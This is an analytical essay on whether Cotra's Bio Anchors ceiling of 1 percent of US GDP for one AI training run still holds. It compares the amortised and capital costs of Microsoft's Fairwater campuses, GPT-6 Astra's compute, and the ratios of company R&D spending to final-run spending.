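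An advantage of capital cost is that outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from satellite images of its cooling equipment and multiplies by a standard cost per watt. Estimating amortised cost also requires knowing how long the run lasted and what share of the site it used. Cloud companies often keep secret who uses a data centre and how much of it they use. If a run used only 60 percent of the site in the example, its amortised cost would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.1 billion, but satellite images would not show the difference.

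### The price inside the 1 percent figure

Cotra priced the final run at the rent for its chips, later with a discount for large companies. For a company that trains on its own campus, the equivalent is amortised cost plus a return on capital, or about $2 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power over 100 days. For a developer that rents its chips, the equivalent is the rent in the contract. Comparing the $38 billion with her ceiling would make the run look about seventeen times as expensive as it is under her method.

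The other measures are useful for different questions. Cottier and colleagues recommend acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer needs and how much it could lose. Capital cost also suits comparing a building programme with the budget of a multi-year project. Rental prices are useful when only the chip-hours are known. They also work well for long-run trends, since Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year at rental prices and 2.4 in amortised terms.

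None of these measures covers the all-in project cost, which Cotra assumed would be five times the cost of the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a developer uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute on the whole project as on the final run, with a median of 2.2. In the four projects they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost, including the value of their shares. Together, the median and the staff figures imply an all-in cost of about 3.1 to 4.3 times that of the final run. At that ratio, Cotra's project budget of 5 percent of GDP would leave 1.2 to 1.6 percent for the final run instead of 1 percent. But the newest of the four models, Gemini Ultra, dates from 2023, and developers may now spend relatively more on experiments.

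## What share of US GDP would a run across the Fairwater network cost?

A 100-day run using every chip at Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses would have an amortised cost of about 0.007 percent of US GDP. Charging the run for the full price of both campuses would raise its share to about 0.12 percent. Both figures are far below Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent. If the campuses grow as planned, the full-price figure would reach a third of the ceiling in 2028, while the amortised figure would still be close to zero.

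### What the two campuses contain

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, from July 2026, put the Georgia campus's IT power at 636 megawatts and its cost at $24.1 billion. Two buildings opened there in October 2025 and two more in June 2026. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, also from July, gives 369 megawatts and $14.0 billion for the one building then in operation.

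Together the sites have 1,005 megawatts of power capacity and cost $38.1 billion. They have as much computing capacity as 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Atlanta site is the fifth-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of.

Both sites cost $37.9 billion per gigawatt. Because this is a standard price, any error in the power estimates carries over to the cost. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of Epoch's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If both estimates were wrong by that factor in the same direction, the two sites would have between 720 and 1,400 megawatts and would have cost between $27 billion and $53 billion.

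Microsoft did not pay all of this itself. The data centre company QTS built the Atlanta campus, and Microsoft is its tenant. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, land and power equipment, QTS probably had to raise about $7.6 billion of Atlanta's cost. Microsoft pays for that part gradually, through rent.

### How large will Wisconsin become?

Epoch AI expects a second Wisconsin building of the same size to open in February 2027, which would bring the campus to 737 megawatts and a total cost of $27.9 billion. It expects nine more buildings in May 2028, for a total of 2,263 megawatts and $85.7 billion. No other campus in its data has a larger planned capacity.

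Both dates look too early. In June, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the second building for completion in 2028, and workers were still installing foundations and putting up steel. Epoch AI had inferred its date partly from how much later land clearing began for the second building than for the first, and partly from a March 2025 company statement.

The later buildings are even less certain. Epoch AI saw workers levelling the ground for them in May 2026 and assumed two years of construction from that point. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reports that the company has since changed its plan from nine buildings to seven larger ones, increasing the floor space from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet. In October, Microsoft was still promising to update residents before any vertical construction began there.

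If power grows in line with floor space, the expansion would supply about 1.7 gigawatts, compared with 1.5 in Epoch AI's estimate. That difference is well within the margin of error. The 2028 figures are still a useful estimate of the finished campus, even if Microsoft doesn't finish it that year.

Some evidence also suggests that the estimates are too low. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for Microsoft to draw 1,480 megawatts in Mount Pleasant in 2026. Epoch AI by default adds about 20 percent to IT power for cooling and other overhead at large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40 percent elsewhere. The first two buildings would therefore draw at most 880 to 1,030 megawatts, depending on the overhead. Grid planners may have allowed for growth that has been delayed, but the gap is at least as large as Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

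Epoch AI's earlier article, *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), projected that the Wisconsin campus would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, with four buildings of around a gigawatt each. That figure probably includes cooling, since the article compares it with a city's consumption. Adding 20 to 40 percent for overhead brings the newer estimate of 2,263 megawatts to between 2.7 and 3.2 gigawatts. On that basis, Epoch AI has lowered its forecast for the whole campus by less than a fifth, but it now expects more and smaller buildings, and expects them later.

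### Why Microsoft's announced investment is so much lower

Microsoft has announced much smaller sums for its two Wisconsin data centres than Epoch AI's figure of $27.9 billion. When it revealed the first in 2024, it put the cost at $3.3 billion, according to w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). The second, a similar facility, brought its commitment in the state to more than $7 billion, according to Daily Security Review's *Microsoft Fairwater Center*.

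The sums Microsoft announced probably leave out most of the computing hardware. At $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding servers, the first building would cost $4.4 billion and the first two together would cost $8.8 billion, both fairly close to Microsoft's figures. Servers and networks would add $19 billion for the two buildings. The announced total also predates the plans for a larger campus, so it isn't comparable with the $85.7 billion projected for 2028.

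Microsoft also estimates that it will have spent $4.7 billion locally on data centre construction in Wisconsin between 2024 and 2028. This figure is easy to confuse with the ones above, but it covers purchases from firms in the state, such as steel and electrical equipment, and excludes the chips, which come from elsewhere.

### Both sites as a share of GDP

US GDP was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, which puts a ceiling of one percent of GDP at $325 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives a third-quarter annual growth rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation, which would raise the ceiling to about $330 billion. The difference is too small to affect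 any of the comparisons here.

The table uses an amortised cost of $2.3 billion per gigawatt for a 100-day run, including a return on the money invested in the site.

| Site and date | IT power | Capital cost | Share of GDP | Amortised cost of a 100-day run | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, now | 0.64 GW | $24.1 billion | 0.074% | $1.5 billion | 0.005% |
| Wisconsin, now | 0.37 GW | $14.0 billion | 0.043% | $0.8 billion | 0.003% |
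| **Both, now** | 1.01 GW | $38.1 billion | 0.12% | $2.3 billion | 0.007% |
| Wisconsin, 2027 | 0.74 GW | $27.9 billion | 0.086% | $1.7 billion | 0.005% |
| **Both, 2027** | 1.37 GW | $52.0 billion | 0.16% | $3.2 billion | 0.010% |
| Wisconsin, 2028 | 2.26 GW | $85.7 billion | 0.26% | $5.2 billion | 0.016% |
| **Both, 2028** | 2.90 GW | $109.8 billion | 0.34% | $6.7 billion | 0.021% |

Excluding the return on capital, maintenance and staff, the run would cost $1.8 billion now and $5.2 billion in 2028. The shares for later years are slightly too high, because GDP will have grown by then. If GDP kept growing at its 2025 rate of 5 percent, before adjusting for inflation, the two campuses would cost 0.31 percent of GDP in 2028 instead of 0.34 percent.

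Adding the Wisconsin site to Atlanta today raises the cost of a run by 58 percent, whether measured as amortised cost or capital cost. By 2028, adding it would make the cost 4.6 times as high. Switching from amortised cost to capital cost multiplies the figure by 16 or 17, whichever sites take part. Someone who reads that a run across both campuses costs a third of the ceiling should therefore check which measure was used before considering the distance between the campuses.

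Even under pessimistic assumptions, the network would cost less than the spending ceiling. Suppose that in 2028 the two sites have 1.4 times as much power as Epoch AI expects, and that each gigawatt costs $60 billion, the top of the range Nvidia has given. The capital cost would then be $244 billion, or 0.75 percent of GDP.

Microsoft could connect more sites. Its announcement of the Wisconsin campus, *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, mentioned several identical Fairwater data centres under construction elsewhere in the United States. Casey reports that the company also plans to build on about 240 acres in Kenosha, 8 miles from its Mount Pleasant campus. Two more buildings are going up at the Atlanta campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant. Without power estimates, we can't calculate what these projects would add, but a typical addition, another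 campus the size of Atlanta, would add 0.074 percent of GDP to the capital cost and 0.005 percent to the amortised cost of a 100-day run.

### How many gigawatts would reach 1 percent?

Dividing the ceiling by the cost of a gigawatt gives the size at which a run would reach it:

- by capital cost: $325 billion ÷ $37.9 billion ≈ 8.6 gigawatts
- by the amortised cost of a 100-day run: $325 billion ÷ $2.3 billion ≈ 140 gigawatts

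The first threshold depends on construction costs. Estimates from Bernstein and Nvidia range from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which would put the threshold between 5.4 and 9.3 gigawatts. The second depends more on how long the run lasts and how quickly the chips lose value. A 270-day run would reach the ceiling at about 52 gigawatts, or about 34 gigawatts if the hardware also lasted only three years.

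Some large collections of data centres give a sense of these sizes:

| Data centres used for one run | IT power | Capital cost | Share of GDP | Amortised cost of a 100-day run | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hypothetical 23 sites | 7.5 GW | $240 billion | 0.74% | $17 billion | 0.05% |
| The five largest planned campuses | 9.1 GW | $345 billion | 1.06% | $21 billion | 0.06% |
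| All 99 AI data centres Epoch AI tracks | 15.7 GW | $595 billion | 1.8% | $36 billion | 0.11% |

The first row is the 10-gigawatt design with sites beside gas-fired power plants. Its 10 gigawatts include cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's $90 billion for the buildings assumes $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity, so the computing hardware must account for about 7.5 gigawatts. At the $37.9 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI now uses, the buildings and racks for those 7.5 gigawatts would cost $284 billion, or 0.87 percent of GDP, so even the capital cost is somewhat below the ceiling. The fibre network costs too little to noticeably change either share.

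The five largest planned campuses are Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle in Indiana, Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI expects their developers to complete them in 2027 and 2028. Their total capital cost would be slightly above the ceiling. However, Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and the others are for Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, so the campuses will share a run only if several rivals agree to it. Their combined construction budgets therefore give some indication of the whole industry's investment, but very little of what anyone would spend on one model.

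In the last row, the capital cost of the 99 AI data centres already in operation exceeds the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP. But if one developer used all of them for 100 days, the run would cost about a ninth of that ceiling.

Microsoft's long-term plans fall well short of that. The company intends to expand its data centres worldwide to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032, more than three times their current capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Microsoft (MSFT) Reportedly Plans a Vast Data Center Expansion*. Much of this capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers. Even if all of it powered AI chips training one model, a 100-day run would cost about $87 billion, or 0.27 percent of today's GDP.

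### Checking the cost against GPT-6 Astra

All these figures start from power. We can check them by starting instead from the amount of computation used to train a recent frontier model. Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to a New York Times article of 15 October that relies on estimates by Epoch AI. Parekh (2026) summarises the article in *AI*, a newsletter post. The article also reports that training GPT-1 in 2018 took 18 quintillion operations, about a fifty-millionth as many.

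OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest ever and said that it used more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). So OpenAI did not train the model at Fairwater, but the run's size is a useful comparison.

#### What Fairwater could do in 100 days

Epoch AI measures the capacity of the Fairwater sites in *8-bit* operations per second. Chips can store each number in 8 bits or, more precisely, in 16, and they perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A developer may use both formats in one run, so it makes sense to calculate both. In 8-bit operations, Wisconsin can perform 8.8 × 10²⁰ a second and Atlanta 1.52 × 10²¹, for a total of 2.4 × 10²¹. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. If the chips run at 30 percent of their theoretical speed:

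- with 8-bit numbers: 2.4 × 10²¹ × 8.64 million × 0.3 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁷ operations
- with 16-bit numbers: half as many, or 3.1 × 10²⁷

Microsoft could therefore fit three to six runs the size of Astra's into 100 days using both campuses. Each run would take 16 to 32 days, or 25 to 51 days using Atlanta alone.

By 2028 the two sites could perform between 1.4 × 10²⁸ and 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, or 14 to 27 times as many as Astra's training required. Epoch AI expects their compute to grow faster than their power because the later Wisconsin buildings should contain newer chips, with about twice as much computing capacity per megawatt.

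The number format also matters for the 23-site design. Its 3.7 million chips have a combined speed of 2 × 10²² operations per second, or about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which looks like an 8-bit rate. If developers trained the model entirely with 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days instead of 5 × 10²⁸.

Astra's chip count fits the estimate of its compute. At Fairwater's rack power, the two campuses hold about 520,000 chips, each with slightly more than twice the capacity of an H100. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 of these chips would take about 12 weeks to perform 10²⁷ operations with 8-bit numbers, or 24 weeks with 16-bit numbers. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said a run of this size would need at least 200,000 GPUs. The researcher appears to have meant H100s,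 in which case the two counts agree quite well.

A job on 100,000 chips would use about 194 megawatts, less than a third of Atlanta's capacity. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia chips for Astra and that it plans to bring four times as much hardware online. If that means 400,000 similar chips, they would need about 780 megawatts. Stargate Abilene, an 824-megawatt campus in Texas, could power all of them by itself.

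#### What that compute costs

At Cotra's original forecast for 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, Astra's training would cost $2.5 billion. Her revised forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ would make it $260 million. Both forecasts are in 2020 dollars.

The current market rent for an H100 is $2.74 an hour, according to the October 2026 index. At 30 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations in an hour. A dollar of rent therefore buys 7.8 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations or 3.9 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit ones. The 16-bit figure almost exactly matches Cotra's first forecast, which she based on the price of a much older chip.

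| How to price the compute | GPT-6 Astra | Both Fairwater sites for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | $2.5 billion | $7.8 billion to $15.6 billion |
| H100 rents in October 2026 | $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Amortised cost | $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion |

The ranges reflect the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Renting both campuses for 100 days costs the same in either format, but an estimate based on a fixed price per FLOP doubles with 8-bit numbers because the chips work twice as fast. The amortised cost for Astra assumes that its chips cost as much to own as Fairwater's.

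The highest figure, $15.6 billion, is 0.048 percent of GDP and less than half of the campuses' capital cost. Astra's training cost less than 0.01 percent of GDP at any of these prices.

Rents are more than three times the amortised cost, a wider gap than the factor of two that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models. The current chip shortage is probably part of the reason. Pricing newer chips as if each were a bundle of H100s is also somewhat artificial. At $5.45 per chip per hour, the median on-demand price for chips released since 2024, Fairwater's 520,000 chips would rent for $6.8 billion over 100 days.

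If compute is priced at market rents, as in Cotra's first estimate, a run reaches the spending ceiling at a smaller size. Renting about one gigawatt for 100 days costs $8.0 billion, so a run of that length would reach 1 percent of GDP at about 41 gigawatts, compared with 140 gigawatts at amortised cost. If large companies pay only a third to a half of the rental price, as Cotra later assumed, the threshold rises to between 80 and 120 gigawatts.

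A large developer could also afford these costs. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. That would have paid for nearly four 100-day runs across both Fairwater campuses at amortised cost, but only one at October 2026 rents. It would have covered less than a quarter of the price of building the campuses.

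## Should the ceiling be kept, raised or applied to something else?

A 100-day run across both Fairwater campuses would have an amortised cost of less than a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling, so a network like Microsoft's is no reason on its own to abandon the ceiling. Companies' current total spending on AI is a better reason to reconsider it. Forecasters could keep the ceiling on each run, raise it, or replace it with a ceiling on what a developer spends on compute over one or more years.

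### The case for keeping a limit on each run

Cotra's ceiling is an estimate of how much someone would pay for a model, and a fibre link between two campuses doesn't make the model more valuable. The link only lets a training run use more power than one site can supply, and the ceiling never included a limit on power.

Recent runs have also cost far less than the ceiling. Training GPT-6 Astra cost less than a hundredth of it, so nobody has yet tested whether spending would stop there.

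Some readers of Cotra's report thought her spending figures were already too high. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considered them closer to upper bounds than to predictions. Cotra estimated a $1 billion run in 2025, and Shah assumed the whole project would cost ten times as much. That $10 billion would have been about 40 percent of Google's $26 billion yearly research and development budget, or 10 percent a year if spread over four years. Shah found this remarkably high for something only five years away.

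Shah was partly right. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about $490 million, half of what Cotra expected. But project budgets did grow as large as Shah had doubted they would. OpenAI, a much smaller company than Google, was on course to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development that year.

### How the spending forecasts have held up

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did much worse than Cotra. Their median forecast for the largest experiment of 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar notes that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates had already shown this to be too low. Those who favoured low numbers argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. After technology shares fell in 2022, Cotra also came to see a billion-dollar run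 by 2025 as somewhat less likely.

Extending both forecasts to 2026 gives about $41 million for the superforecasters and $1.4 billion for Cotra, in 2020 dollars. At market rents, which Cotra also used, GPT-6 Astra cost between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. Cotra's figure is close to that range, while the superforecasters' is too low by a factor of 30 to 60. At amortised cost, Astra's total would be somewhat below Cotra's figure but still at least ten times the superforecasters'.

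In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander asks why Cotra's report put transformative AI around 2050, much later than most forecasters now expect. He relies on John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. Both versions of the model were close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Training became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecast was a 30 percent improvement. When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

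This is good evidence that Cotra understood how spending would grow in the early years. It is almost no evidence about the ceiling, because the largest runs in those years cost less than 1 percent of it. The ceiling would also matter much less if the 2030 date turned out to be right, because on Cotra's path the most expensive run that year costs $6 billion, about a fiftieth of the ceiling.

Critics of Alexander's review reply that a forecast should be judged by its answer, and that this one was off by about two decades. They add that developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering. In the critics' view, this changed the relationship between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. Others respond that longer computation soon becomes expensive, so training still matters most. Either way, a developer can now pay for some extra ability after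 training, and a limit on the cost of a training run doesn't cover that spending.

Another criticism applies directly to the ceiling. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought the model was overconfident because it gave its main variables single values instead of ranges. The 1 percent figure combines three such values: the yearly budget, the number of years, and the ratio of project cost to final-run cost. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of two, independently of the others. Some of the errors would cancel out, and the typical combined error would be:

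- 2^√3 ≈ 3.3

The ceiling would then be somewhere between 0.3 and 3.3 percent of GDP, or between about $100 billion and $1.1 trillion.

### How much of a project's cost is the final run?

The ratio of 5 is the easiest of the three values to check, because several companies' spending figures have become public. The first useful figures were OpenAI's. According to reports based on investor documents, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users in 2024. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which would put actual 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives about $5 billion for research and development compute.

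Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. It probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, so OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

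*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column of the table shows what the ceiling would be if a project had Cotra's budget of 5 percent of GDP and divided its spending as each company did.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Ratio | Ceiling for one run |
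|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 0.5% of GDP |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 0.6% of GDP |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 1.1% of GDP |

Denain and Wu suggest that a company at the frontier has to test many ideas, while a follower can learn which ones worked. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because about 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model. OpenAI is the best guide to a project at the frontier, and its ratio is twice the one Cotra assumed.

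Cotra expected the ratio to fall below 10 as final runs became more expensive. OpenAI's ratio was still about 10 in 2024. It may have risen since, because OpenAI's research budget nearly doubled in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than its predecessor's.

These ratios only approximate what Cotra had in mind. They compare a company's whole research budget with the final runs of several models, whereas a project devoted to one model could leave out unrelated research. But they also exclude salaries. According to Epoch AI's spending breakdown, staff cost a third as much as research compute at MiniMax and two-fifths as much at Z.ai. Including all staff would raise the ratios to about 6 for MiniMax and 11 for Z.ai.

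How synthetic data is counted makes an even larger difference. Epoch AI counts it as research spending, but the same-final-model test counts any data used to train the final model as part of the run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use about 20 percent of its compute for training runs, 20 percent for generating training data and 35 percent for experiments. For those three uses, the ratio of total compute to the run's compute is 3.8 if the data is a separate expense and 1.9 if it is part of the run.

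Ratios of both 2 and 10 are therefore plausible. With Cotra's project budget, a ratio of 2 allows a run costing 2.5 percent of GDP, or $813 billion at the 2026 level, and a ratio of 10 allows one costing 0.5 percent, or $163 billion. The lower spending figure seems to fit frontier companies' behavior so far better, though much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts as part of the run.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in 2025. Spending on research has apparently kept growing faster than the cost of serving customers,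 even as Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

This split doesn't separate experiments from final runs. If research took two-thirds of the $8.9 billion and Anthropic divided that research spending as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs would have cost about $600 million in those six months. If Anthropic divided it as MiniMax did, they would have cost $1.3 billion.

### The case for raising the ceiling

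Cotra derived the ceiling from the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, American government projects that were funded by taxes and earned no revenue. But an AI company can sell what it makes and borrow against future sales. If investors expect large enough profits, a public megaproject is a poor guide to how much they will spend.

Spending in 2026 supports this argument. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital expenditure during the year, which is 2.2 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide AI capital spending at almost $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US GDP. By Epoch AI's figures, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year and Apollo 0.8 percent. Cotra allowed for 1 percent a year.

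Anthropic alone has compute commitments of $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is 2.8 percent of US GDP and more than half of the $1.6 trillion that Cotra's five-year project would cost today.

Anthropic could pay for part of this from its own funds. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Anthropic proposed in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell another 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Anthropic didn't exist when Cotra wrote her report, but its cash is now comparable to that of the technology giants whose reserves she reasoned from.

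It has also been able to borrow against revenue it had not yet earned. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. The larger part works as follows:

1. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys racks of Google's TPU chips as they become available.
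2. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its payments repay the investors.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the racks. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee. Investors lent it at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent for most of the guaranteed debt. A further $15.2 billion paid for data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

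How far should the ceiling rise? If the hyperscalers' current spending is a guide, a project might get 2 percent of GDP a year for five years, or 10 percent of one year's GDP. The limit for one run then depends on the ratio again:

| Project budget, as a share of one year's GDP | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, from the historical precedents | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
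| 5 percent, Cotra's adjusted figure | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 percent, from 2026 capital spending | 5% | 2% | 1% |

If the budget and the ratio both double, the result is still the original 1 percent. A forecaster who raises the ceiling because companies spend more than expected should therefore also account for the small share of that money that goes to final runs.

Anthropic's debt is also only weak evidence that investors would pay a similar sum for one model. The investors were funding five years of computing capacity, and they lent against racks that another customer could use and payments that Anthropic can fund from all its products. If a training run fails, they can't recover its chip-hours and rent them out.

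#### What an industry total shows

Industry-wide spending shows how many chips and how much money one developer could have if it gathered them all, but not that any developer can or would do so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest served smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

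The total looks much less extraordinary when divided among several companies. If five hyperscalers shared the $700 billion equally, each would spend $140 billion, or 0.43 percent of US GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Each company would also use the equipment for many models and customers. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or 0.15 percent of GDP. Adding this to the hyperscalers' investment would count some chips twice, because OpenAI rents much of its capacity from cloud companies.

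Industry totals may become a better guide to single developers. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. Their combined share reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Even then, the chips would be divided between two rivals, and each would use many of them to answer customers' requests.

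Each kind of spending should also be compared with the matching limit. The capital cost of a campus network covers several years of computing, so it should be compared with Cotra's five-year project budget, which is 5 percent of one year's GDP.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP | Comparable limit in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day run on both Fairwater sites now, amortised | $2.3 billion | 0.007% | 1% for a final run |
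| Both Fairwater sites in 2028, capital cost | $110 billion | 0.34% | 5% for a five-year project |
| OpenAI's compute in 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% | 1% a year for a project |
| Anthropic's compute commitments | $895 billion | 2.8% | 5% for a five-year project |
| Hyperscalers' AI capital spending in 2026 | $700 billion | 2.2% | none, since several companies share it |

Measured against the project budget, the 2028 Fairwater network would use about 7 percent of the limit, instead of a third. Anthropic's commitments are the only item in the table that comes near its limit, and they include the cost of serving customers. If two-thirds of the $895 billion went to research and a tenth of that to final runs, Anthropic would spend $60 billion on final runs. That is 0.18 percent of GDP, and it would be divided among all the models Anthropic trained over those years.

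### Limiting yearly spending instead

Developers seldom decide separately how much to spend on one run. They sign contracts for years of capacity and divide it among experiments, final runs and customers, often changing the division as they go. They also reuse base models and keep training them. A limit on total compute spending would apply however the developer labelled the work, and moving compute from a final run to experiments would not change the total.

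Such a limit would also be reached much sooner. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If that spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass 1 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2028. If research compute cost ten times as much as final runs, that year's final runs would cost only about 0.1 percent of GDP. They could not reach 1 percent until the company was spending 10 percent of GDP a year on research compute alone.

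Cotra avoided this problem by letting a project save up five years of spending for one final run. If a developer instead trains one large model a year, a budget of 1 percent of GDP allows the following:

- ratio of 2: 0.5 percent of GDP, or $163 billion for the final run
- ratio of 5: 0.2 percent, or $65 billion
- ratio of 10: 0.1 percent, or $33 billion

These sums are still very large. At amortised cost, $33 billion would almost pay for 100 days' use of all 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks.

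Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier labs comes closest to this approach, because it bases the limit on the industry's total investment. OpenAI and Anthropic can expand quickly for now by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once they have most of it, they can only grow as fast as the industry produces more. To keep quadrupling their compute every year, they would then need worldwide AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Some of the tournament's forecasters had made the related point that AI's effect on the economy might raise the spending ceiling with no clear limit.

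A yearly limit also has weaknesses. The industry already spends more than 1 percent of US GDP a year, so anyone applying that figure to a single developer would need a new argument for it. To predict when someone could train one very large model, forecasters would still have to estimate how much of the budget goes to the final run. But they would state that estimate separately and could correct it using new company accounts, which seems an advantage over a single number with the ratio hidden inside it.

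#### A government project on the scale of Apollo

If any developer concentrated its spending on one run, it would probably be a government. In 2025 Epoch AI examined what the United States could do if it took over private companies' AI chips and invested the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo had at their peaks. The higher share came to $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would allow a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if 80 percent went to hardware and hardware became 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

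A second estimate, based on Nvidia's projected sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 200 times the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the gain would come from pooling the companies' chips, which would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five even without faster construction.

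The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI assumed the hardest case, in which all of that power had to reach one place. It found that a government could supply it by giving the project first claim on new gas-fired plants or by taking power from existing ones. The new generating capacity might cost $8 billion, about 1 percent of three years' spending.

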